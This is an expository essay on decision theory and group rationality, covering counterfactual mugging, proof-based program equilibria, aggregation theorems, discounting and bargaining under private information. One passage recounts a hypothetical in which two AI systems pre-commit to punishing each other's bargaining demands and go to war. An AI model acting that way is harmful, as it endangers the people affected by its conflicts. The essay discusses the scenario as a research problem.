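| Accept whether winning or losing | $499,999.50 |
| Accept only when winning | $0 |
| Accept only when losing | $0 |
| Veto every trade | $0 |

Alice could get stuck vetoing everything if she considered her responses to winning and losing separately. She would see no gain from accepting a loss if she assumed that winners veto, or from accepting a win if she assumed that losers veto. If she compared whole policies instead, she would see that accepting everything is better.

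But choosing a policy in advance is not enough. A causal agent who had to choose before the toss would still plan to veto her losses, because her plan does not cause Bob's. Alice also has to count the link between her choice and his:

| | Chooses after learning the offer | Chooses a policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only what her choice causes | Vetoes a loss | Vetoes a loss |
| Also counts her choice as evidence about Bob's | Vetoes a loss | Accepts a loss |

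### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* is the best-known puzzle of this kind. Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what people will do, tells Carol that it tossed a fair coin and got tails. It asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Carol will never meet Omega again, and she did not hear about the game in time to commit to paying.

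Before the toss, Carol's expected gain is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 if she is someone who pays, and zero if she is someone who refuses. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents refuse and updateless agents pay. One commenter on Nesov's puzzle defended paying by imagining that Omega tells Carol the coin came up heads, but she gets nothing because she would have refused to pay on tails. She would then wish she were the sort of person who pays. Another commenter replied that the coin has already landed, and that paying now cannot raise her chance of getting $10,000.

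Carol's best policy depends on whom she expects to meet. Other commenters imagined a rival being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. With Nesov's dollar amounts, paying is the better policy only if, given that Carol meets one of the two beings, the chance that it is the rival is less than about a third.

Alice's problem is harder than Carol's in one respect, because Bob has to be willing to lose a dollar himself, whereas Omega's payment follows automatically from its prediction. If Carol had heard about the game before Omega made its prediction, she could have solved the problem, even as a causal agent, by signing a contract to pay a penalty if she refused. But if Alice bound herself to accept every loss, Bob could veto his own losses and still collect his million on tails. She needs to be someone who accepts a loss only if Bob would do the same.

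In *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before that decision, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if their positions were reversed, on the condition that the other would have done the same. The essay also raises doubt about whether the poor person can predict the rich one's thoughts.

### Repeated dealing and concern for others

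People who would never pay Omega might still pay a friend. In another comment on Nesov's puzzle, your friend Bob sees the last two tickets in a lottery while you are out, and one of them will win $10,000. He buys you one for $100, but it loses, and he asks you for the money. One reader would pay because the ticket was worth $5,000 in expectation when Bob bought it. Another noted that the $100 would also be an investment in the friendship.

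Causal agents can accept losses for this second reason. Suppose that after each toss, Alice and Bob face the same coin toss again with probability c, and that each will stop accepting losses if the other ever vetoes one. By accepting a loss now, Alice pays $1 to keep future gains worth c/(1 − c) × $499,999.50 on average. This is worthwhile if c is more than about two in a million. But if they know which toss will be the last, a causal agent will veto a loss on that toss, and so has no reason to accept one on the toss before it, or on any earlier toss.

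In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, suggests instead building a causal agent who cares what happens to others. Alice would accept her loss if she valued each of Bob's dollars at more than a millionth of one of her own. But this changes what she wants. Both would then benefit from either trade, so they would have no conflict for a decision theory to resolve.

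Each of these solutions is usually harder than Soares's figures suggest. The next table compares his example with one in which the winner gains $3 and the loser loses $2. The solution from logical decision theory depends on how much more likely Bob is to accept a loss if Alice's procedure accepts one than if it vetoes one.

| | Gain $1,000,000 or lose $1 | Gain $3 or lose $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain to each if both accept | $499,999.50 | $0.50 |
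| How much more likely Bob must be to accept if Alice does | one in a million | two in three |
| Chance of another toss that a causal agent needs | about two in a million | four in five |
| Value Alice must put on each of Bob's dollars | a millionth of a dollar | two-thirds of a dollar |

Even a very weak link between the traders' choices is enough when a million dollars is at stake, but with ordinary stakes Alice needs good evidence about how Bob would choose.

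### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can get this evidence by reading each other's code. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. He defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

The simplest program for Alice and Bob accepts a loss only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If Bob submits this program, Alice's best reply is to submit it too. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a single comment to one copy makes the other stop cooperating.

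Alice's program could instead run Bob's to see what it does, but if Bob's also runs hers, neither ever finishes. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) solve this with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate. In a version adapted to this case, Alice's program accepts a loss if it can prove, from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic, that Bob's program would accept one, and otherwise it vetoes. Bob's program applies the same rule to Alice's.

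Both programs accept a loss rather than wait forever for each other. To see why, let A be the statement that Alice's program accepts a loss, and B the statement that Bob's does.

1. If A is provable, Bob's program will find the proof and accept, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. This conditional statement can itself be proved from the programs' definitions.
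3. Löb's theorem holds that if arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement itself.
4. "A and B" is therefore provable. Both programs find a proof and accept.

The programs will not both veto, although that outcome also looks consistent at first, because both search for proofs of acceptance, not of vetoes. As long as the axioms prove nothing false, Alice's program will also never accept a loss if Bob's would veto one.

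Alice and Bob do not need to write identical programs. Barasz and colleagues show that the method works for programs in different languages, and even for some that use different axioms. They also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. Defecting against such a program would earn Bob an extra 50 cents on average in the million-dollar case. Real programs can only search proofs up to some length, but a bounded version of Löb's theorem gives the same result if the limit is high enough. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium.

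These results give Alice and Bob a way to link their choices even if they think differently. But a program equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so causal traders can use it too. They only have to submit readable programs before the toss and be unable to change them afterwards. The code then enforces the trade, so they don't need a court. Only a logical decision theorist would accept the loss without this preparation.

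### Whether accepting the loss is rational

Many philosophers think that an agent who accepts the loss is making a mistake. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of what each option will bring must choose the best one. Alice knows that accepting will cost her $1 and that vetoing will cost her nothing, so the principle requires her to veto.

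In MacAskill's main example, which has much higher stakes, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted the opposite, she would not have put a bomb there. The predictor makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, although the agent can see the bomb. MacAskill considers this far worse than anything that causal or evidential decision theory recommends.

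The defence is that people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb in it. Before the prediction, taking the left box is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid the death. A commenter on a later critique compared the bomb case to Parfit's hitchhiker. Once the passenger is in the city, she too is certain that paying will only cost her money, so paying violates Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who thinks she should pay must reject or restrict the principle.

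Neither side has changed its position much since. In a later critique, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures everyone who believes in the theory. The commenter replied that one can invent such a punishment for followers of any theory. Yudkowsky and Soares had already limited their claim to "fair" problems, where an agent's results depend only on how she acts in the problem, though they have no formal definition of fairness. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* calls the debate an impasse and suggests treating such theories as being about commitment.

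The dispute about markets depends less on whether accepting is rational than on whether capable traders will accept. Schwarz calls functional decision theory's advice "insane" in cases like blackmail, but he partly supports Soares on this point by allowing that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes if they followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that causal agents would want to change how they decide in future problems of this kind. However, a causal agent would do this only where the change itself would affect how others treated her, so she would have no reason to become someone who accepts losses for the sake of a stranger who will never learn anything about her.

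### When two procedures count as the same

MacAskill has another objection that affects Alice more directly. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which meaning is right.

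The case of Alice and Bob raises the same difficulty. We can describe them as both following the rule "accept when you lose", or as following different rules, since she accepts on tails and he accepts on heads. Functional decision theory recommends accepting only if the two decisions depend on the same procedure, so its recommendation appears to depend on which description we use. FairBot avoids this problem because it only has to prove that Bob's program accepts on heads, which is true or false however we describe the program. But it needs access to the program's code to do this.

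Without the code, Alice may know something about Bob that still doesn't link their choices in the way functional decision theory requires. In MacAskill's example, a predictor might know only that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another. Alice might likewise have noticed that people from her town and people from Bob's usually treat losses alike. On MacAskill's reading, functional decision theorists would treat this as a mere correlation and veto. An evidential agent who chose her policy before the toss would use the correlation.

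Schwarz objects to the reasoning itself. What a procedure outputs for a given input is a mathematical fact, so a different output, which Alice has to imagine, is impossible. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false premise, so Alice could as easily conclude that Bob would accept if her procedure vetoed. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be false, and that people often work out how others' predictions of them would change if they acted differently. They admit that nobody yet knows how to infer these dependencies from observation, and call this perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which has since presented the theory in a philosophy journal, also relies on the idea that several things can depend on one decision function.

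### Choosing the terms, and racing to commit

The million-dollar case has an obvious solution because Alice and Bob are in identical positions. Suppose instead that the chance of heads is 3/4, so Alice is three times as likely to win as Bob.

| | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both always accept a loss | $749,999.75 | $249,999.25 |
| Alice always accepts, Bob accepts a third of the time | $249,999.75 | $249,999.75 |
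| Both veto | $0 | $0 |

Nash's bargaining rule selects the first row, but someone who thinks both should gain equally would pick the second. If Alice will accept her losses only if Bob always accepts his, and Bob insists on equal gains, both end up vetoing. If they have had no contact, they cannot even find out that they disagree. Proof-searching programs do not remove this problem, because someone has to decide which terms the programs will look for.

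If Bob can show that he has already committed to equal gains, Alice does best by going along, because $249,999.75 is better than nothing. Each therefore wants to commit before the other. Daniel Kokotajlo described the danger of this race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do so at the same time, they crash.

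Kokotajlo argues that updateless agents are especially exposed, because becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent who waits may learn what others have committed to and give in, so she has a reason to commit before she has thought carefully. The order of commitments here depends on what agents have learned about each other, not on clock time. He imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining rule allows, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. When they meet, they go to war.

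Kokotajlo argues that agents may make their commitments before they are intelligent enough to foresee this problem, though he is not certain that the problem is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first proposed that an agent should avoid simulating the other agent until it has made its own commitment. The paper now acknowledges what might be a fatal flaw in this argument, and claims only that the proposal could stop small disagreements from becoming disasters.

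The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, studies safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that would leave them all better off. Its 2026 agenda, *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, includes tests of whether current AI systems would be compatible with such changes. The group expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well the results will apply to later systems.

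### How well the members know each other

Alice and Bob both understand the two offers in the same way. A commenter on Soares's dialogue doubted that the parts of a mind always would. Parts that deal with similar things may understand each other well, but distant parts can communicate only through intermediaries or the few concerns they share. These distant parts would struggle to agree on what an offer means or what is fair, and any understanding they reached might fail in new situations. The commenter thought intelligence would help but would not always be enough.

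Another commenter replied that an agent can assign probabilities to whatever she does not know. The reply imagined a population in which 25 per cent always cooperate, 33 per cent never do, and 42 per cent understand decision theory. If Bob comes from this population, and the last group accept a loss only if Alice would, her expected gains are:

| | Gain $1,000,000 or lose $1 | Gain $3 or lose $2 |
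|---|---|---|
| Alice accepts a loss | $334,999.50 | half a cent |
| Alice vetoes a loss | $125,000 | 37.5 cents |

So Alice can act sensibly without knowing exactly what Bob is like, but with ordinary stakes this means vetoing. The first commenter also asked what she should do if there were 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities instead of three, or if she had not considered the true one.

This uncertainty matters more in larger groups. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, ten people can each pay $1,000 to vote, and each will receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. Functional decision theorists vote if they all know that they reason alike. Suppose one of them thinks each of the others has only a 90 per cent chance of reasoning as she does, independently of the rest, and that anyone who reasons differently will stay at home. The chance that all nine others vote with her is about 39 per cent, so voting is still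 worth the $1,000 cost. If she needed a hundred others instead of nine, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000, and she would do better to stay at home.

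## Whether a group that takes every gain has one utility function

Soares concludes that a group whose members take every gain open to them, through side payments, contracts or some other means, will behave like a single utility maximiser. *Why Not Subagents?* states the same inference as "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". The inference holds if the members agree about the odds and choose once, at the start, among all the plans open to them. It can fail if they disagree about the odds, differ in patience or bargain over each offer as it arrives.

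### Efficient plans and weighted sums

Suppose nobody sells sausage pizza any more, so David and John must choose mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or a lottery among them. David's utilities for the three pizzas are 1, 2 and 3, and John's are 2, 3 and 1. On a graph with David's expected utility on one axis and John's on the other, each pizza is a point, and the lotteries fill the triangle between them. A choice is efficient if no other choice would help one man without hurting the other. The efficient choices are those on the triangle's edge from pepperoni to anchovy.

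We can draw a straight line through any point on that edge so that no part of the triangle lies beyond the line. The line's slope gives each man a weight, and with those weights, no other choice has a higher weighted sum of their utilities than the choice at that point.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that a plan covering many decisions is efficient if and only if it maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights. The proof assumes that the members can pick a complete plan at random before they start. Without that option, the result can fail. If the only choices are 3 units of utility for Alice, 3 for Bob, or 1 for each, then 1 each is efficient, but it doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any weights.

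David and John's weights determine how the pair rank the pizzas:

| David's weight (John has the rest) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| More than 2/3 | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |

The middle row is the ranking that their contract produced when both men gave up their vetoes.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, credit this kind of result to John Harsanyi, but his aggregation theorem of 1955 starts from different premises:

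- Each member's preferences over lotteries fit an expected-utility function.
- The group's preferences over the same lotteries also fit one.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group also prefers whatever every member prefers, the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

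The second premise is what Wentworth and Soares disagreed about. Harsanyi's theorem describes the form of a group's utility function if the group has one, so it cannot show that a group will acquire one by taking gains. The triangle argument is more useful to Soares because it requires only that the group choose an efficient plan.

Even then, the weights may not determine the whole contract. In the one-offer example, when the chance of starting with anchovy was 3/4, John always waived his veto and David waived his a third of the time. That contract maximises a weighted sum only if David's weight is exactly 2/3. But at that weight, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7/3, so the sum is the same however often David waives. The frequency does matter to David, because always waiving would leave him worse off than having no contract.

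The weights in the group's utility function may leave a whole edge of efficient plans tied, and some of these plans may be worse for one member than walking away. The members then have to break the tie by bargaining. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem for his framework.

### Where the weights come from

Efficiency alone doesn't determine how large each weight should be. As Critch points out, a plan that serves one player and ignores the other is efficient too. The members set the weights by bargaining, and the result depends on what each could get without a deal.

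In a competitive market, wealth plays this role. Consider again the market in which Alice gives peppers twice the weight of mushrooms and Bob does the opposite, both with logarithmic utilities. If Alice owns a share s of the wealth, trading leads to the allocation that maximises

s × (Alice's utility) + (1 − s) × (Bob's utility).

More generally, each trader's weight, called a Negishi weight, is 1 divided by the utility she would get from an extra dollar. A rich trader gets a large weight because an extra dollar adds little to her utility, not because anyone decided she deserved it.

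This explains why the market's choices depended on its past. Alice and Bob began with equal wealth, but trading changed their weights. Alice ended with 75 units and Bob with 72 when prices came in one order, and the amounts were reversed when the same prices came in the other order.

They could have prevented this path dependence by trading as before but agreeing in advance to even out their wealth at the end. Whichever order occurred, each would have finished with 73.5 units, and the market would have held 73.5 peppers and 73.5 mushrooms. If they had thought the two orders equally likely, both would have gained from the agreement, because with logarithmic utilities an even chance of 75 or 72 units is worth only √(75 × 72), or about 73.48.

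This supports Soares's view that a market that takes every gain would act like one agent, because insurance against changes in wealth is one of those gains. But the gain here is only about 0.02% of each trader's wealth, so even a small fee would deter them.

### When members disagree about the odds

The insurance worked because Alice and Bob agreed about the chances. Suppose instead that Alice thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.9 and Bob thinks it is 0.1. They adopt an efficient plan that gives their expected utilities equal weight. The part of the plan that deals with rain maximises

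½ × 0.9 × (Alice's utility) + ½ × 0.1 × (Bob's utility).

Alice's utility therefore counts nine times as much as Bob's if it rains, and one-ninth as much if it stays dry. If each of them gives the next day the same chance of rain as the first, a second wet day would raise her weight to 81 times his.

Critch proves that a group following any efficient plan judges what is good for each member by that member's own beliefs, and multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member gave to what the group then observed. If the members share the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, present the same result as a framework for training an AI system with several owners, and test it on a simple agent.

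In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27 units, compared with 20 if the robot always cuts the cake in half.

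A robot whose weights never changed could not carry out this plan reliably. It would halve the cake if Alice's weight was between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise it would favour the same person whatever the colour. If the weights shift, the plan is best whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

The plan amounts to a bet. Critch and Russell compare the robot to someone who holds the money while two friends bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year would not otherwise affect anything the friends do, but the person holding the money has to know it to decide whom to pay.

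However, betting on the cake is not a certain gain. Whatever the cake's colour, the bet produces 30 units of utility in total, while halving the cake produces 40. If the true chance of red is q, Alice gets 30q on average and Bob gets 30(1 − q), so at least one of them averages 15 or less. Alice and Bob therefore cannot both expect to do better by betting than by halving if they use the same estimate of the odds. A group that always halves the cake passes up a bet that both members want, but it can still be strongly efficient.

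Soares's claim therefore holds if "every gain" means every certain gain. Wentworth and Lorell need more than this, because they judge a contract by what each member expects from it. They suggested that bets might make the contract work when David and John disagree about future offers. But a bet makes the men's weights depend on what happens, so a contract with a bet may no longer give the pair a fixed ranking of pizzas.

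### Whether shifting weights rule out a single agent

In the rain example, the group treats one unit of Alice's utility as worth nine units of Bob's on a wet day and one ninth of a unit of Bob's on a dry day. A utility function that depends only on who gets what has to use the same exchange rate in both kinds of weather. The group must therefore pass up bets that both members want, ignore one of the members, or care about the weather even though neither member does.

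In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) credit Philippe Mongin with a general result of this kind from the 1990s: people's differing subjective probabilities cannot be combined into one representative probability.

The group has a utility function if we let it care about the weather. With equal starting weights, it acts like someone who puts the chance of rain at 1/2 and cares about 0.9 × Alice's utility + 0.1 × Bob's if it rains, and 0.1 × Alice's + 0.9 × Bob's if it stays dry. This resembles Soares's earlier move of adding the owners' names to the outcomes, but it is harder to defend because Alice and Bob care about the weather only as a way to settle their disagreement, while traders care who owns what.

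Critch also compares the group to a single agent who is unsure how a hidden coin toss landed. The toss decided both how the world works and what is worth pursuing, so either Alice has accurate beliefs and the right utility function, or Bob does. The agent would treat rain as evidence for Alice's side and shift towards her beliefs and her goals together, as the group does. Critch calls the hidden variable a fiction, but suggests that people who think roughly this way might feel that they were discovering answers to moral questions by observing the world.

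All this assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen a weather forecast that Alice has not, she should want to hear it before she bets, and might accept a smaller weight in return. Critch leaves open how the two should trade information and how to stop them from misstating their beliefs. The plan also needs enforcement, because once it rains, Bob would rather go back to equal weights, and he can insist on them if he still has a veto.

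### Syndicates

A group may look more like a single agent if we consider only its choices among sums of money. Economists call a group that shares the proceeds of risky ventures a syndicate. Suppose Alice and Bob form a syndicate, with weights w and 1 − w, and both have logarithmic utility for money. If a venture pays t dollars, the efficient plan gives Alice wt and Bob the rest. For any w, the weighted sum of their utilities is then log t plus a constant. The weights therefore affect how the pair split the money but not which ventures they choose.

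This works even if they disagree about rain. Their plan adjusts the shares to the weather, and the pair chooses ventures like one person with logarithmic utility who thinks the chance of rain is 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), where w is Alice's weight. With equal weights, that is 0.5. After a wet day, Alice's weight is 0.9 and the pair's estimate for the next day is 0.82. The estimate rises for the same reason the odds rose in the earlier example of traders betting on the weather.

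So this syndicate has one utility function over its total money, but it has one over divisions of the money only if that function depends on the weather. By contrast, in the example with peppers and mushrooms, the market's choices made no sense in terms of totals, and specifying who owned what helped explain them.

The result depends on Alice and Bob having similar attitudes to risk. Suppose Alice still has logarithmic utility, but each dollar is worth the same to Bob however many he has. If they agree about the odds, an efficient plan gives Alice a fixed amount and Bob whatever is left. If the total is less than that amount, Alice gets all of it.

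| Alice's guarantee | A certain $100, or an even chance of $60 or $150? |
|---|---|
| $50 | They take the gamble. Alice gets $50 either way, and Bob averages $55 instead of $50. |
| $200 | They take the certain $100. Alice gets everything, and the gamble is worth only about $95 to her. |

The guarantee depends on the weights, so this pair's attitude to risk depends on the bargain that set them. Once the weights are fixed, the pair still has a utility function over money. If they also disagree about rain, they no longer have one, because Alice's guarantee is then higher on wet days than on dry ones, which makes the pair cautious about different sums in different weather.

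### Composite agents

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) ask when every member of a group would benefit from merging into one agent. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to different outcomes, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To merge the members, they take a weighted sum of these utilities and convert it back into probabilities. With two members of equal weight, this means multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome, taking the square root and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

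They prove that all members can gain from such a merger only if there are at least three possible outcomes. If the composite simply averages the members' probabilities, they can never all gain.

A small example shows how a merger can help both members:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Member B | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Composite | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

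The merger raises each member's expected utility from about −0.375 to −0.360, because it makes their shared favourite a little more likely. But either member could have done better alone by choosing outcome 1 every time. In this framework an agent acts by sampling from its probabilities, so it does not maximise its assigned utility. Merging recovers some of the utility lost this way. Traders who already maximise their own utility lose none, so the theorems do little to show whether they would merge. The model also assumes that the group maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, whereas Harsanyi derived the sum from other premises.

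### When members differ in patience

Members who agree about the odds can still disagree about how long to wait. Suppose Alice values each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, and Bob values it 0.5 times as much. Each unit the group receives gives both of them one unit of utility, and they add their discounted utilities with equal weights.

| | 10 units at the earlier date | 14 units one period later |
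|---|---|---|
| Choice between now and next period | 10 + 10 = 20 | 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6 |
| Choice between next period and the one after | 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 | 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84 |

A group may take 10 now over 14 next period, but prefer to wait for the 14 when both dates are one period further off. Jackson and Yariv prove that every weighted sum of members' discounted utilities has this bias towards the present if at least two members with positive weight differ in patience. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group gives consumption t periods away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Psychologists and economists use this formula, hyperbolic discounting, to describe individuals who keep changing their plans.

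If Alice and Bob go back to equal weights each period, an outsider can pump them. Suppose they are due to receive 10 units next period. The outsider offers 13.5 units the period after instead, and they accept, because 13.5 × 1.06 = 14.31 is more than 14. When next period comes, he offers 9.5 units at once for the 13.5. They accept again, because 2 × 9.5 = 19 is more than 13.5 × 1.4 = 18.9. They end up with 9.5 units instead of 10. (A veto would have stopped this, since Bob loses from the first swap.)

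The group can avoid the pump by keeping its original weights. In the later period, this means giving Alice 1.8 times Bob's weight, because she discounted that period less. After ten periods, her utility counts about 357 times as much as his. The plan is efficient and consistent, but it eventually serves almost only the most patient member.

They could also try to agree on a single discount factor, such as 0.7. But suppose someone offers them 48 units now and 100 units in two periods, in return for 140 units next period.

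| Discount factor | Value of the offer |
|---|---|
| Alice, 0.9 | 48 − 126 + 81 = +3 |
| Bob, 0.5 | 48 − 70 + 25 = +3 |
| The compromise, 0.7 | 48 − 98 + 49 = −1 |

Alice and Bob both want the offer, but the group refuses it. These amounts come from the formula 100(δ − 0.7)² − 1, where δ is the discount factor. The square is zero at 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so we can build a similar offer for any compromise other than Alice's or Bob's discount factor.

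Jackson and Yariv's theorem turns this into a general result. Its premises are:

- Each member has a constant discount factor and a smooth utility function that increases with each period's consumption.
- All the members evaluate the same stream of consumption.
- The group has a smooth utility function over such streams, and prefers one stream to another whenever every member does.
- The group ranks two streams in the same way if the same extra period comes before both, and ignores any period in which they are equal.

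The group must then use the discount factor of one of its members. If no two members share a discount factor, the group's preferences are entirely that member's. The offer to Alice and Bob needed three periods; with only two, an average discount factor can work, at least when all the members have the same utility function.

Majority voting doesn't help either. Jackson and Yariv show that it leads to cycles among streams of consumption if the members share a utility function and no majority has the same discount factor. They also ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose for groups whose members had different discount factors, which they assigned by changing what tokens were worth. Three quarters of the people choosing favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent.

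*Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom 2024) proves a related result that Arrow described to Milgrom in the last week of Arrow's life. It concerns environmental policies that depend on the current state of the world but not on the date, which Arrow thought should be irrelevant. If everyone has a different discount factor and any state can follow any other, a policy that is efficient in every state must be one person's favourite. An efficient plan has to favour patient people more as time passes, and a policy that ignores the date cannot do that.

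Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that results like Jackson and Yariv's confuse consistency with two other properties: ranking two delayed rewards the same way when both move further off, and choosing the same way whatever the date. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have the first property, but it can be consistent if it gives up the second and lets its choices depend on the date. Under Alice and Bob's fixed plan, for example, the group would take 10 units over 14 in the first period and make the opposite choice in the next. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) derives preferences of the same kind from its own model.

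Jackson and Yariv's theorem therefore allows such a group to have a utility function. Alice and Bob's fixed plan maximises one that gives period t a weight of ½ × 0.9ᵗ + ½ × 0.5ᵗ. They cannot have a utility function with a constant discount factor unless they ignore one person's preferences or turn down offers that both want.

### One bargain or many

Even members with the same beliefs and the same patience can lose by bargaining too late. Suppose a fair coin toss decides what Alice and Bob will have to divide:

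| | Alice's utility per item | Bob's utility per item |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: 10 peppers | 3 | 1 |
| Tails: 10 mushrooms | 1 | 3 |

If they wait for the toss and then use Nash's bargaining rule, they will each take half of whatever they get. Alice gets 15 units of utility on heads and 5 on tails, an average of 10, and Bob also averages 10. If they bargain before the toss, they can agree that she will take all the peppers and he will take all the mushrooms, which gives each an expected utility of 15.

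The same people using the same rule do worse because they apply it to each offer as it comes, instead of in advance to a plan for all the offers. If peppers and mushrooms were both sure to arrive, Alice and Bob could split each and swap afterwards. Here only one arrives, so once the coin has landed, Alice has no mushrooms to offer Bob for his peppers.

The late bargains also imply different weights. An equal split of the peppers maximises a weighted sum of utilities only if a unit of Bob's utility counts three times as much as a unit of Alice's, and an equal split of the mushrooms requires the reverse. When members disagreed about rain, weights that changed with events let both of them gain by their own estimates. Here they agree that the coin is fair, and the changing weights leave each of them expecting a third less than they could have.

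A group with fixed, equal weights would make the same choices before and after the toss. It would give the peppers to Alice and the mushrooms to Bob, because that produces the highest total utility. But if the coin lands heads, Bob gets nothing under this plan and would get 5 units from a new bargain, so he will try to renegotiate unless something holds him to the plan.

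## Gains that real groups leave untaken

By the end of the dialogue, J and N agree on a weaker claim, though neither offers evidence for it, that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps. J thinks this matters for AI alignment because he hopes to learn about people and machines by studying markets and bacteria. N doubts that it matters much.

### What private information costs

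One reason to expect missed gains is that people hide what things are worth to them, which was the basis of an earlier objection to contracts. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that if a seller and a buyer each know only their own valuation of an object, no bargaining procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.
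- Neither person can gain by misstating their valuation.
- Neither person expects to lose by taking part, whatever their valuation is.
- No outsider pays a subsidy.

The theorem applies to haggling, sealed bids and every other way of bargaining, even though its honesty condition seems to exclude procedures in which people shade the truth. For any such procedure, a broker could ask people for their true valuations and do the same shading for them, which gives an honest procedure with the same results.

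The proof assumes that the two valuations are independent, that each can fall anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap. The result can fail if only a few valuations are possible. Suppose the object is worth either $1 or $4 to the seller and either $0 or $3 to the buyer. A fixed price of $2 then captures every gain, because trade is worthwhile only when the object is worth $1 to the seller and $3 to the buyer.

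Suppose Alice has a mushroom that is worth s dollars to her and b dollars to Bob, and that s and b are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Bob values the mushroom more half the time. If they traded every time he did, their average gain would be 1/6 of a dollar, counting the other cases as zero.

A broker could get them to be honest by charging Bob whatever Alice says the mushroom is worth and paying Alice whatever Bob says it is worth. Each person's answer then affects only whether they trade, not their own price, so neither has a reason to lie. But the broker takes in Alice's value, s, and pays out Bob's value, b, so he loses the whole gain from trade, which is 1/6 of a dollar on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

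Without a subsidy, Alice and Bob could each write down a price and trade at the average if Bob's is higher. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in which Alice asks for ⅔s + ¼ and Bob offers ⅔b + 1/12, where s and b are what the mushroom is worth to her and to him in dollars. If it is worth 50 cents to her and 70 cents to him, she asks for 58 cents, he offers 55, and they don't trade. They trade only if it is worth at least 25 cents more to him than to her. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no procedure without a subsidy has a higher average gain in this case.

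To calculate that gain, let d be the difference b − s. Its density is 1 − d for positive values, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from ¼ to 1, which is 9/64.

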